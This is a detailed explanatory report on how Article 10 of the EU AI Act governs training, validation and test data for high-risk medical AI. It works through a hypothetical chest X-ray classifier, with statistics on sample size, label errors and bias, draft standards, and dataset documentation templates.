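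The proposal had no general exemption for research. In the Council of the European Union's copy, the article on scope excluded military AI and some foreign authorities, and the preamble protected legitimate research only in connection with the ban on manipulative systems. Most academic work would still have stayed outside the law, because a team that trains a model for a journal article does not develop it to market it or put it into service. But researchers who ran a system they had built, such as an institute dispatching real ambulances with its own experimental model, could have been providers with the full set of data duties.

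The Act contains two exemptions, which ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces:

- Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, including their output, that someone specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before anyone markets them or puts them into service.

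Article 2(6) exempts a working system as long as its only purpose is scientific, such as a university's model that measures lung damage in old scans to study how a disease progresses. Article 2(8) exempts the development phase of any system, including a commercial one, so the company developing the example classifier can rely on it until launch. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment left Article 2(6) unchanged.

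Both exemptions have limits. According to Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act still applies if research leads to a system that someone markets or puts into service, and a general AI tool does not become exempt just because a researcher uses it. Testing in real-world conditions has its own rules. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the 2026 amendment extended the Act's scheme for such tests to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, while leaving other laws on testing in place. The company could not try its classifier on current patients and treat the trial as exempt development.

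*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act can still affect researchers, and discusses legal changes and interpretations that would ease the problem. The warning probably matters most for university hospitals, which may use the same system for both research and patient care. Once doctors rely on the system's output in routine care, scientific research is no longer its sole purpose.

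The two exemptions cover systems, models and activities, not data, so a dataset from an exempt project is not exempt when it is used in a product. When the company trains the example classifier on a public research dataset and sells the classifier, Article 10 applies to those images as it does to any others. The university that published the images does not retroactively become a provider and has no duty to write the records the company now needs.

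Although Article 2(8) delays the legal duty, the company has to do that work itself and start before launch, because Article 10 governs how a provider develops its system. If nobody recorded how the scans were labelled, the company could have radiologists relabel a sample, add scans with better records, or stop using the dataset. The Act's transitional rule protects systems already on the market, so a dataset from 2019 has no special status in a product launched in 2029.

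### Six cases

The table shows how these rules will apply to six situations once the high-risk duties begin. Privacy law may add obligations in all six.

| Situation | Is there a high-risk system? | Who owes what under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A published research dataset that nobody has built on | No, there is no system at all | Nobody owes anything |
| The same dataset, used for the example classifier | Yes, a medical device | The company owes all the provider's duties, including Article 10 for the data it uses. The publisher owes at most a written agreement, and none if its licence is open-source |
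| A hospital archive, used for an in-house tool | Usually not through the product route, but yes if Annex III covers the use | In the first case the hospital owes nothing under Article 10. In the second it owes everything a company would |
| Patient records used only to test a rule-based system | Yes, if the software is an AI system and qualifies as high-risk | The provider owes Article 10 for the testing data only |
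| Data used solely for scientific research | No, Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exclude it | Nobody owes anything, unless someone later markets a resulting system or puts it into service |
| Data behind a general-purpose language model that a company builds into a device | Yes, the device | The model's maker owes documentation and a written agreement. The device's maker owes Article 10. The original source of the data probably owes nothing directly |

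When a hospital builds its own AI tool, whether Article 10 applies to its data depends on what the tool does. Article 10 does not cover the archive used to develop an image classifier if the hospital builds the classifier within the limits that medical device law sets for in-house devices. If the same hospital builds a tool that ranks emergency patients, it has to govern its archive as a company would, though it has the advantage of supplying its own data and can easily consult the staff who labelled it.

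The proposal was less clear about tools that a hospital makes for its own use. Its definition of putting into service included own use "on the Union market", which left room to argue that software that never leaves a ward is not on any market. The Act, as shown in the online edition SpringLex, refers to own use "in the Union", which removes that ambiguity. A hospital that gives its tool to another institution loses the in-house exemption, and the data duties can then apply through the product route.

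The hospital that supplied the example classifier's archive could therefore hold two legal positions in relation to the same images. It would be a supplier to the company, with at most a duty to make a written agreement, and the provider of any triage tool that it trained on the images itself.

For systems that do not involve training a model, Article 10(6) applies the criteria only to testing data. For example, a company selling software that recommends antibiotic doses by reasoning from encoded medical guidelines has no training data, but the patient records it uses to test the software must meet the criteria. The European Commission's summary of Article 10 suggests a broader duty, applying the requirements to all datasets used in high-risk systems even where no training takes place, but the Commission notes that its summaries are not binding.

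The Act defines AI systems more narrowly than the proposal did. The *Text Annotation Handbook* notes that the 2021 definition included expert systems and statistical approaches. Recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A fixed checklist that adds up points for a patient's symptoms is therefore not an AI system, and the Act does not cover the records used to check it.

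The language model is the hardest case because it can fall under two sets of duties. Makers of general-purpose models must document their training and testing and inform companies that want to build on the model. *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024) points out that if such a model becomes part of a high-risk system, the duties for high-risk systems must be met as well. As amended, Article 25(4) expressly names AI models, and the open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models, so even the maker of a freely downloadable one must have a written agreement with the device company. Schnurr would have the maker describe the model's training, validation and testing data separately where relevant.

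The device company may also have to apply Article 10 to the text on which the model first learned language, but this is less clear. Read literally, Article 10 covers that text, because it was used to fit the model's parameters and is therefore training data. But no device company could examine a large part of the internet for gaps in its coverage of patients, and the people who gathered the text had no medical purpose in mind. Under a workable reading, the company would have to apply Article 10 in full to the data it chooses for adapting and testing the device, and obtain what information it can about the rest. The Act does not state this limit, so the company cannot be sure that a notified body would accept it.

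A hospital can be in the same position without developing anything. Under Article 25(1), a hospital that takes a general chatbot already on the market and uses it to triage emergency patients becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital would be responsible under Article 10 for data it had never seen, and the handover rule would give it no right to ask about them.

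## What does the law require of training and test data?

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage its training, validation and testing data carefully, to look for bias and correct it, and to use data that suit the patients and places the system is meant for. The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible. The article sets no minimum number of patients, no maximum share of wrong labels and no measure of bias. The company behind the example classifier will have to choose those figures and justify them to its notified body, unless European standards set them first.

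### How the provider must manage its data

Article 10(2) lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover "in particular", so the list is not exhaustive.

The company first has to make design choices: which lung diseases the classifier should mark, whether it should accept side views as well as front views, and how much to shrink the images before the network processes them. These choices limit what the classifier can learn from the data. For example, a tumour a few millimetres wide may disappear when an image is shrunk, and collecting more images would not solve this problem.

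The proposal's only wording on collection was "data collection". Italy asked for "data collection process" in comments that the Council of the European Union circulated. The Act went further and covers collection processes, the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. *Recital 67*, which explains Article 10 in the Act's preamble, gives compliance with privacy law as the reason for including the original purpose. Origin also matters for quality. The hospital took its X-rays because doctors suspected that something was wrong, so the archive may hold few healthy lungs. If staff used a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, the network could learn to treat that machine's images as a sign of disease.

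Preparation includes labelling, cleaning, updating and combining data. Under *Recital 67*, labels are part of the data set, so a sharp X-ray with the wrong diagnosis attached is a data error. The example classifier's two data sources may use different labels. For instance, the hospital's radiologists may have recorded "consolidation" (fluid or other material filling part of the lung) where the public dataset has "pneumonia", which is only one possible cause. The company would then need a rule for combining the two labels.

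The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. If software produced the public dataset's labels by scanning radiologists' written reports, "no pneumonia" may only mean that the report did not mention pneumonia. A radiologist who had seen the same patient's pneumonia a week earlier might have written just "unchanged". The company would be assuming that patients whose reports don't mention pneumonia don't have it, and it should check a sample of images before relying on that.

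Next, the provider assesses whether enough suitable data exist. The proposal called for a "prior" assessment. The Act omits that word, but a company that waits until after training to check whether it has data from enough patients may have to start again.

The rules on bias changed more. The proposal required an "examination in view of possible biases", without limiting which biases or expressly requiring the provider to do anything about them. The Act limits the examination to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and adds a separate duty to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The limit makes little difference to a diagnostic system, because a bias that makes it miss disease in some patients affects their health. The new duty matters much more, because under the proposal's wording a company could have found that its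 classifier missed more disease in women, recorded the fact and argued that it had complied with this requirement.

Article 10 emphasises feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose radiologists write their reports after seeing the classifier's marks, and the company then uses those reports to label images for retraining. If the classifier and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the company labels the image as a healthy lung and retrains the classifier on it. Recital 67 warns that such biases can grow gradually and amplify existing discrimination. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) therefore expects manufacturers to keep looking for bias after release, using the system's logs and their own monitoring of devices in use.

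The last item on the list is gaps or shortcomings in the data. The proposal referred to "any possible" ones, while the Act covers relevant ones that prevent compliance. For example, if the archive contains few children, that gap stops being relevant once the company restricts the intended purpose to adults. If the company wants to include children, it cannot fix the gap just by giving those few more weight in training, because that adds no information about how disease looks in other children.

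*Recital 67* allows a provider to use certified outside services to verify its data governance, the integrity of its data sets, and its training and testing practices. This could help a small company, but the provider remains responsible for the result.

### What qualities the data must have

Article 10(3) also requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For medical AI, the MDCG specifically names age, gender, sex, race, ethnicity, geographical location and medical condition, along with the environment of use and the system's input measurements. Each relevant characteristic should appear often enough for the results to apply to the target population.

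A provider can meet the criteria by combining data sets. For example, the company could use the public dataset to fill gaps in the hospital's archive. But if most of the diseased patients come from the hospital and most of the healthy ones from the public dataset, the classifier can score well by recognising the source of an image. It could then fail at a third hospital, even though the combined data would look balanced in a summary of age, sex and diagnosis.

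Article 10(4) requires data sets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as the intended purpose requires. A classifier trained on images from a large teaching hospital may be used in a rural clinic with older scanners, different diseases and less experienced staff. The company does not necessarily need training images from every country where it sells the classifier. But it would have trouble showing that it had considered the setting if it had never tested the classifier on images from a clinic like those of its customers.

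The same criteria apply to training, validation and testing data, although the three sets are used differently. A provider may want a higher proportion of diseased patients in its training data than a hospital normally sees, so that the network has enough examples to learn from. If it used the same proportion in testing, it would misjudge how often an alarm is correct in practice. Since the article ties the criteria to the system's intended purpose, a provider can reasonably argue that "representative" need not mean the same mix of patients in each set.

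### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The 2021 proposal required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Read literally, this wording would have put a provider in breach for one mislabelled X-ray among a million.

In autumn 2021, Denmark objected that error-free data sets "would be impossible to attain", in comments circulated by the Council of the European Union. It supported firm data requirements but found the article "rather ambiguous" and feared that providers, especially small ones, would not know when they had complied. According to Denmark, the Commission had already explained that it did not expect error-free data and that the requirement should be read in light of the state of the art. Denmark wanted the text to say this, and proposed a level of relevance, representativeness and accuracy "appropriate to the intended purpose of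 the system", taking account of the state of the art as far as possible.

In January 2022, under France's presidency, the Council of the European Union's compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), inserted "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors". According to the accompanying note, data sets can never be completely free of errors. The text also moved a reference to the state of the art into Article 8, where it would cover all the requirements for high-risk systems.

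Denmark's wording might have been easier on providers. A company can nearly always remove a few more errors by paying another radiologist to check the labels, so "the best extent possible" could require more work even when the remaining errors no longer matter. The Act as adopted reduces this problem by adding "in view of the intended purpose". For a system that only reads X-rays, for example, a wrong diagnosis matters far more than an error in a patient's recorded height. The legislators also put "sufficiently" before "representative", which the January 2022 text had left unqualified.

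Recital 67 makes clear that "to the best extent possible" also qualifies "complete", which is not obvious from Article 10 alone. The recital adds that the requirement should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques, so the company may remove names or replace exact birth dates with ages without making its data set legally incomplete. The European Commission's online summary of Article 10 still describes the data as "free of errors" without the qualification, so a provider who relied on it would think the law stricter than it is.

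| Subject | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 | As amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of data | "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" | Relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose | Unchanged |
| Collection | "data collection" | Collection processes, origin and, for personal data, original purpose | Unchanged |
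| Bias | Examine the data for possible biases | Examine them for specified harmful biases, then detect, prevent and mitigate these | Unchanged |
| Gaps | Identify any possible gaps and how to address them | Identify relevant gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them | Unchanged |
| Place of use | Geographical, behavioural or functional setting | Adds "contextual" | Unchanged |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Article 10(5) permits their use with safeguards | Article 10(5) permits it under more detailed conditions | Article 10(5) deleted; Article 10 refers to the new Article 4a |
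| Systems that do not train a model | Data governance that ensures compliance with paragraph 2 | Paragraphs 2 to 5, for testing data only | Paragraphs 2 to 4 and Article 4a(1), for testing data only |

The last row also goes back to January 2022. Denmark had said it was unsure what the proposal's paragraph 6 covered, and the French text replaced that paragraph with the rule on testing data. The change narrowed the duty to testing data but made it stricter, because those data now had to meet the quality criteria as well as the governance rules.

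The 2026 amendment moved the permission to use special-category data for finding and correcting bias into Article 4a, but did not change the quality criteria. Article 10(1) now lists Article 4a(1) among the "quality criteria" that data sets must meet, although a permission to use sensitive data is not a quality of a data set. The 2024 text had the same flaw because its reference to paragraphs 2 to 5 included the permission. Article 10(1) is best read as requiring a provider who uses patients' ethnic origin to check for bias to meet the conditions of Article 4a, without requiring anyone to add such information to every data set.

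### How many patients a test set needs

"Sufficiently representative" has no number attached, but statistics can show what a provider needs for a particular claim. Suppose the company wants to state the example classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of diseased patients whose X-rays it marks. It expects about 90% and wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. The usual formula for estimating a proportion gives the number of diseased patients required:

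1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3, rounded up to 139

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors for 95% confidence. The expected sensitivity is 0.9, the expected share of missed cases is 0.1, and the margin is 0.05. Healthy patients do not count, because they cannot show whether the system misses disease. If 10% of patients have the disease, the company needs about 1,390 patients in all. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

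One hospital's archive could easily supply 1,390 patients, but the same precision is much harder to reach for a small subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 2% of patients and also has 10% prevalence, only 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, of all patients belong to it and have the disease. An ordinary sample would need 139 / 0.002 = 69,500 patients to include enough of them. A test set of 5,000 would include about ten, giving a margin of roughly 19 points either way, so the true sensitivity could be in the low seventies when the measured figure is 90%.

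The company could search other archives for about 1,390 members of the subgroup, or for 139 members who have the disease, instead of collecting 69,500 X-rays. Article 10(3) allows this because a combination of data sets can meet the criteria. The resulting test set would no longer match the hospital's normal mix of patients, so the company should report the subgroup's results separately or weight them before calculating an overall figure. It also needs to know who belongs to the subgroup, and if the subgroup is ethnic, that information is special-category data.

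The formula assumes that each patient provides independent evidence. Three X-rays of one person taken in the same week provide little more evidence than one, so the company should count patients, not images. For the same reason, it should keep all of a person's X-rays in either the training data or the testing data. Otherwise the network may do well on the test partly because it was trained on X-rays of the same patients.

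### What wrong labels do to a test result

Even a large test set gives the wrong answer if its labels are wrong. Suppose that the classifier is right about 95% of patients, that each label is either "diseased" or "healthy", and that 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. The classifier scores a point whenever it agrees with the label. That happens when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question:

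0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The classifier therefore scores 90.5%, and even a perfect one would score only 95%.

Labelling errors that are not random can instead make a classifier seem more accurate than it is. If the same software labelled the training and test images, the classifier may learn the software's mistakes, and the test will then count them as correct. If the classifier and the labels are each wrong for 5% of patients, the measured accuracy could be anywhere from 90%, if they are never wrong about the same patient, to 100%, if they always are. A provider that knows only how many labels are wrong therefore cannot tell whether its score is too low or too high.

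Label errors can lower measured sensitivity far more than measured accuracy when the disease is uncommon. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, 5 diseased patients are labeled healthy and 45 healthy patients are labeled diseased. The test set then appears to contain 140 diseased patients, 45 of whom are healthy. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of the diseased and 95% of the healthy would flag about 92.5 of those 140 on average, so its measured sensitivity would be 66%, while its measured accuracy would be 90.5%.

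The company can estimate the error rate by having several radiologists relabel a random sample, and then adjust the score. Radiologists disagree, so the new labels will not be perfect, which supports Denmark's objection. But the calculation is a good reason to apply "the best extent possible" most strictly to testing data. A network can often average out random mistakes across many training images, whereas a mistake in a test label directly affects the performance figures that the provider gives to hospitals.

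### What the law leaves open

Article 10 refers to the people on whom the system is intended to be used, but a provider can define that group in several ways. For a chest X-ray classifier sold across the EU, the group could be everyone who has a chest X-ray, or only the patients of hospitals likely to buy it. The group is harder to define when the intended purpose is vague. A provider that specifies adults in emergency departments defines it much more clearly than one that offers only "an aid to diagnosis".

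It is also unclear whether "sufficiently representative" means that groups appear in their natural proportions or that each group is large enough to study. In a test set of 5,000, natural proportions would give the 2% subgroup 100 patients, ten of them diseased, while the precision calculated above would require 1,390 patients, 139 of them diseased. The second reading better fits the duty to find bias, since ten diseased patients can reveal only a very large difference in performance. But no provider can apply it to every combination of characteristics. Four age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups already make 40 subgroups, which would need 5,560 diseased patients in total. The provider has to decide which subgroups face a plausible risk and explain the choice.

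Whether a system looks fair can depend on the measure of bias. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy people in each of two groups, but 20% of the first group have the disease and only 5% of the second. Its error rates are the same for both groups. Yet when it marks an X-ray, it is right 69% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second, so a marked patient in the second group is much more likely to have an unnecessary follow-up scan. As long as prevalence differs and the classifier makes both kinds of mistake, it cannot have equal error rates and also be right equally often when it marks an X-ray. Article 10 does not specify which of these a provider should prefer. For a tool meant to catch serious lung disease, comparing missed cases seems the better starting point, but a provider should report both measures.

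The law does not set an acceptable number of errors either, and the calculations suggest that one overall percentage would be a poor rule. The same 5% of wrong labels lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than five points but its sensitivity by 29 points. Similarly, "complete" might mean that every patient's record has a label and an age, or that every relevant kind of patient is included, and a data set can easily meet one standard but not the other.

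Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both credit scoring and X-rays, but Denmark's concern about small providers still applies. A large manufacturer can afford statisticians to defend its choices, while a small one may learn only during the assessment that its notified body wanted a different subgroup or better labels.

### The draft standards on datasets and bias

Harmonised standards should fill many of these gaps, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes data quality among the subjects in preparation. The work belongs to a joint committee, JTC 21, of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Two of its drafts matter most for Article 10:

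- prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, would define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.
- prEN 18283, on managing bias, would define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from the data or from choices in the algorithm.

In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport outlined the dataset standard as it stood in June 2025. Davenport convenes the working group responsible for both drafts. The outline treated raw data and annotations separately, which suits medical images because a sound image can have the wrong label. It also covered deliberately corrupted data, the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets, and the "semantic independence" of testing data. That phrase presumably means that test data must be independent in substance and not merely stored in a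 different file. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise legal phrases such as "strictly necessary", one of the conditions for using sensitive data to correct bias.

The bias standard may also leave a gap. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, the standard addresses bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. For example, a company could specify in advance that it accepts lower sensitivity in patients over 80. That lower sensitivity might not count as unwanted bias under the standard, but it could still be a bias that affects health under Article 10, which does not depend on what the provider intended.

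Both drafts are late, and neither can yet give a provider the presumption of compliance. The working group reviewed them at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. ETUC reported in February that it aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry in which national standards bodies vote and comment. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, still listed both as under development. The German standards body, DIN, has since listed a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026 on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its page of the same name for the dataset standard lists no published draft.

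The same committee's quality-management standard, prEN 18286, is a rough guide to how long the rest may take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open its enquiry in October 2025. The enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, but ILNAS listed the standard as published by July. At the same pace, the bias standard would appear around the summer of 2027, a year before the duties begin for medical devices. The dataset standard would come later, and the company behind the example classifier may have to collect and label its data before that standard is published.

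CEN and CENELEC (2025) have also made an exception for the AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, they can skip the final formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first edition could contain faults that experts have already pointed out, and a provider that follows it may soon have to revise its data practices.

Until then, providers can use documents with less legal weight. *Standardised bias?* mentions a European technical report on data governance and quality for AI and a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, but notes that neither is a standard. Both documents can still help the company choose and explain its methods.

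The Commission has promised guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10. It had not yet adopted them when the MDCG wrote its guidance in June 2025, and the MDCG planned to wait for the guidelines before working out how the data rules apply to medical devices.

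## What must the technical file say about the data, and can a dataset datasheet supply it?

The technical file must cover the origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data, and the main characteristics of the data used for validation and testing. A datasheet written by a dataset's compilers can supply much of this information. But the compilers do not know what the provider later did with the data or how the provider's system performed, and they cannot judge whether the data suit a product they have never seen.

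### When the provider writes the file, and who may read it

The provider must draw up the file before it markets the system or puts it into service, and must keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, which includes the 2026 changes, the file must show that the system meets the requirements and give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this. A medical device needs only one file for both the AI Act and device law.

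The technical file is due by launch, but the company behind the example classifier should start its notes when it acquires the data. It can redo a poor accuracy test in 2028, but by then it may not be able to find out who labelled an X-ray in 2014.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The article does not specify whether the ten years run from the first copy or the last. If the company sold the classifier from August 2028 to August 2033, the period could end in 2038 or 2043, and the later date is the safer assumption. Each member state must set conditions for keeping the file available if a provider goes bankrupt.

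Article 18 lists documents but not the data themselves, so the file may still exist after the images it describes have been deleted. This is certain for some data, because under Article 4a a provider that uses special-category data to correct bias must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Nobody can then repeat the test on the same records, so an authority that wants to know how the provider compared ethnic groups will depend on what the provider wrote down.

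Hospitals and patients have no right to see the file under Article 11. A hospital receives the instructions for use, in which the provider must include information about the training, validation and testing data only "when appropriate", as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights have more access. Under the 2026 amendment, an equality body investigating whether the classifier misses disease in women would ask the market surveillance authority (the national authority that polices products on sale) for the documents, and the authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, such bodies also keep any power under other laws to ask a company directly.

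The think tank Open Future made a related complaint about open-source AI in *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards*, objecting that the draft Act gave developers no regulatory incentive to release their training data. Chest X-rays often can't be released for privacy reasons, but a good description of them need not identify any patient. The company could publish its datasheet voluntarily, and a hospital choosing between two classifiers would have reason to ask for it.

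### The simplified form for smaller firms

The Commission's proposal required the same technical file from start-ups and multinationals. In January 2022, under the French presidency, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) suggested letting small and medium-sized firms submit "any equivalent documentation meeting the same objectives" if the authority approved. This would have given those firms flexibility, but they could not have known beforehand whether the authority would accept their documents.

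The Act has a standard form instead. In the 2024 wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, small and medium-sized firms could give the Annex IV information "in a simplified manner" on a form the Commission would design. The Commission was to design it for small and micro-enterprises, although medium-sized firms could use it too. The 2026 amendment removed this mismatch and extended the form to small mid-caps (companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover), according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026).

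ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the change, also welcomed the requirement that notified bodies accept the form. This requirement is new only for forms from small mid-caps, because the 2024 text already required notified bodies to accept them from smaller firms.

The simplified form probably won't save a small company much work on its data, because Article 11 simplifies how the company presents the elements of Annex IV but does not remove any of them. Describing a labelling procedure takes an afternoon if the company already knows the procedure, but finding out what it was could take months.

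### What Annex IV requires

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out nine points that the file must cover where they apply to the system. Several concern ordinary product information, such as the hardware the system runs on, the standards the provider followed and a copy of its declaration of conformity. Information about data belongs mainly under these:

- Point 2(b): the key design choices and assumptions, including assumptions about the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.
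- Point 2(d): the training data and training methods.
- Point 2(g): the validation and testing data, the metrics, any potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
- Point 3: the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups, and the foreseeable sources of risk.
- Point 4: why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system.

Point 4 was added to the 2021 proposal. It matters for medical AI because a correctly calculated metric can still mislead. When a disease is uncommon, for example, high accuracy can hide much lower sensitivity. Under point 4, a company that reported only accuracy would have to explain why that was the right measure for a tool meant to detect disease.

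The legislators changed point 2(d) less. The Council of the European Union added "a general description" of the training data in January 2022, and the Act kept that wording. The 2026 amendment did not change Annex IV, though the Commission can update the annex as technology develops.

Read by itself, Annex IV requires more detail about training data than about testing data. Point 2(d) covers the provenance, labelling and cleaning of training data, while point 2(g) covers only the "main characteristics" of the validation and testing data. But Annex IV sets only the minimum content of the file, which must also demonstrate compliance with Article 10, and that article applies to all of these data. The provider should therefore explain the test labels as fully as the training labels.

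The provider must separately document its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for development work. Under Article 17, these include procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing and filtering data. For example, the company might state in its quality management documents that two radiologists check every new batch of labels, while in the technical file it would record what they found in the batches used for this classifier.

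### A specimen entry for the example classifier

Under point 2(d) of Annex IV, the provider must present "the data requirements in terms of datasheets" where relevant. Annex IV does not define a datasheet or prescribe a template. In machine learning, a datasheet usually describes a dataset, but the Annex IV datasheet must also describe the training methods, which the dataset's curator has no way of knowing.

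The following entry shows the level of detail the company might aim for. All the figures are invented, and the entry assumes the company has restricted the classifier to adults.

| Subject in point 2(d) | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| General description | 190,000 front-view chest X-rays of 85,000 adults: 150,000 images from the public dataset, version 2.1, and 40,000 from the hospital archive |
| Provenance | Both sources consist of images taken for ordinary care. The public images come from one hospital outside the EU and date from 2011 to 2016. The archive images date from 2018 to 2025 |
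| Scope and main characteristics | Age, sex and type of X-ray machine are known for every patient, ethnic origin for none. Portable machines produced 4% of the public images and 30% of the archive images |
| How the company obtained and selected the data | It downloaded the public dataset on 3 March 2027 and received the archive under a written agreement. It left out side views, patients under 18 and images without a radiologist's report |
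| Labelling | Software labelled the public images from written reports. One radiologist labelled each archive image. The company counts both "pneumonia" and "consolidation" as signs of lung disease. Two radiologists together reviewed 2,000 randomly chosen public images, one per patient, and rejected the software's label for 120 |
| Cleaning | The company removed 1,300 duplicates and 450 unreadable files before arriving at the totals above |
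| Training methods | The company started from a neural network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on both sources. It kept all images of one patient in the same data set |

The label review is the most useful part. The radiologists rejected 6% of the sample, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, which implies roughly 9,000 doubtful labels among the 150,000 public images. With these figures, a notified body can ask whether that is acceptable and what the company did about it. An entry that read "publicly available chest X-rays with expert labels" would give it no basis for those questions.

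The figures on portable machines also show why the file should describe each source separately. Portable machines produced 18,000 of the 190,000 images, or 9.5%. This combined percentage does not show that 12,000 of the 18,000 came from the hospital archive. The network therefore learned what such images look like mostly from one hospital's equipment and patients.

If the company plans to retrain the classifier every year, it should describe the retraining in advance under point 2(f), which covers pre-determined changes. It would then need to describe the added images separately for each round.

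### Templates for describing datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, made the word "datasheet" common in machine learning. It proposes that a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains and how others should use it. Answering these questions can reveal unnoticed faults. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models. When researchers wrote a datasheet for it, they found several thousand duplicate books and a heavy skew towards certain genres.

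#### Healthsheet

Healthsheet adapts this questionnaire to health data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues, who all worked at Google Research, drafted a version from the published literature on machine learning in health, revised it based on interviews with the 21 experts, and tried it on three public datasets. The datasets contained electronic health records, clinical trial data, and measurements that patients took with smartphones.

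The interviews raised points that a general questionnaire can miss. Machine-learning researchers mostly raised a dataset's composition and the differences between its versions, while clinicians raised device calibration, the hospitals involved and the rules on who could be included. One clinician said most people would not know what it meant for X-rays to come from a particular hospital's neonatal unit. Another concern was how a dataset defines a disease, because a definition of heart attack based on certain tests or symptoms can leave out women and people from ethnic minorities.

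Such definitions can be decades old. Doctors commonly measure disability in multiple sclerosis on a scale first defined for men hospitalised by the US Army during the Second World War. A provider would not learn this history from a datasheet that only names the scale.

Much of what the clinicians wanted to know corresponds to Article 10, which covers where the data came from and the setting in which the system will operate. The evidence for the Healthsheet questionnaire itself is weaker. The team recruited some experts through earlier participants, which may have favoured people already interested in documentation. None of the three trial datasets consisted of medical images, so Healthsheet has been tested less on the kind of data that the example classifier uses.

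#### The Healthcare AI Datasheet

Siddik and Pandit wanted a form that also supports legal compliance, so they expanded 18 fields from *Datasheets for Datasets* to 55 fields in ten sections. The additions cover the period and population that the data represent, likely biases and attempts to correct them, privacy risks, applicable laws and restrictions on use. The form is machine-readable, so software can check whether a curator has left a field empty. The format could also help later, because the 2026 amendment entitles fundamental-rights bodies to receive documentation in machine-readable form.

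The form has an important weakness for Annex IV. Siddik and Pandit's descriptions of its ten sections don't mention how the data were labelled or cleaned, though point 2(d) lists both. Elsewhere in the paper, they do discuss bias from the people who label data. A company using the form would have to add a record of these procedures, perhaps by borrowing questions from Healthsheet.

Siddik and Pandit also report finding no earlier approach designed for clinical or medical research data, although Healthsheet had appeared in 2022. In their comparison, their form does better than three general templates on most counts. This is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the categories to fill gaps they had found in the other templates.

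They could not test the form on real data either. They searched the dataset platforms Kaggle and Hugging Face, but most datasets there lacked even the basic information that older templates require. Finding the rest in papers and reports would have taken too long, so they filled in the form for hypothetical datasets. This shows that the fields make sense together, but not that a hospital could complete them. Their search is perhaps more informative, since a company looking for training data would find the same information missing.

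#### STANDING Together and the study of five templates

STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, has published consensus recommendations on what a health dataset's documentation should contain, with separate recommendations for dataset users. This division suits the AI Act well because a dataset's curator and an AI system's provider know different things.

The November 2025 preprint *Dataset Documentation for Responsible AI* used the documentation recommendations to assess five templates: the original Datasheet, the Dataset Nutrition Label, Accountability Documentation, Healthsheet and the Data Card. It also examined how often people use these templates and gathered views from people who produce and use health datasets. None of the templates was widely used or fully suited to health data. The preprint recommends a standard approach for health datasets, with clear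 guidelines and tools that automate part of the work.

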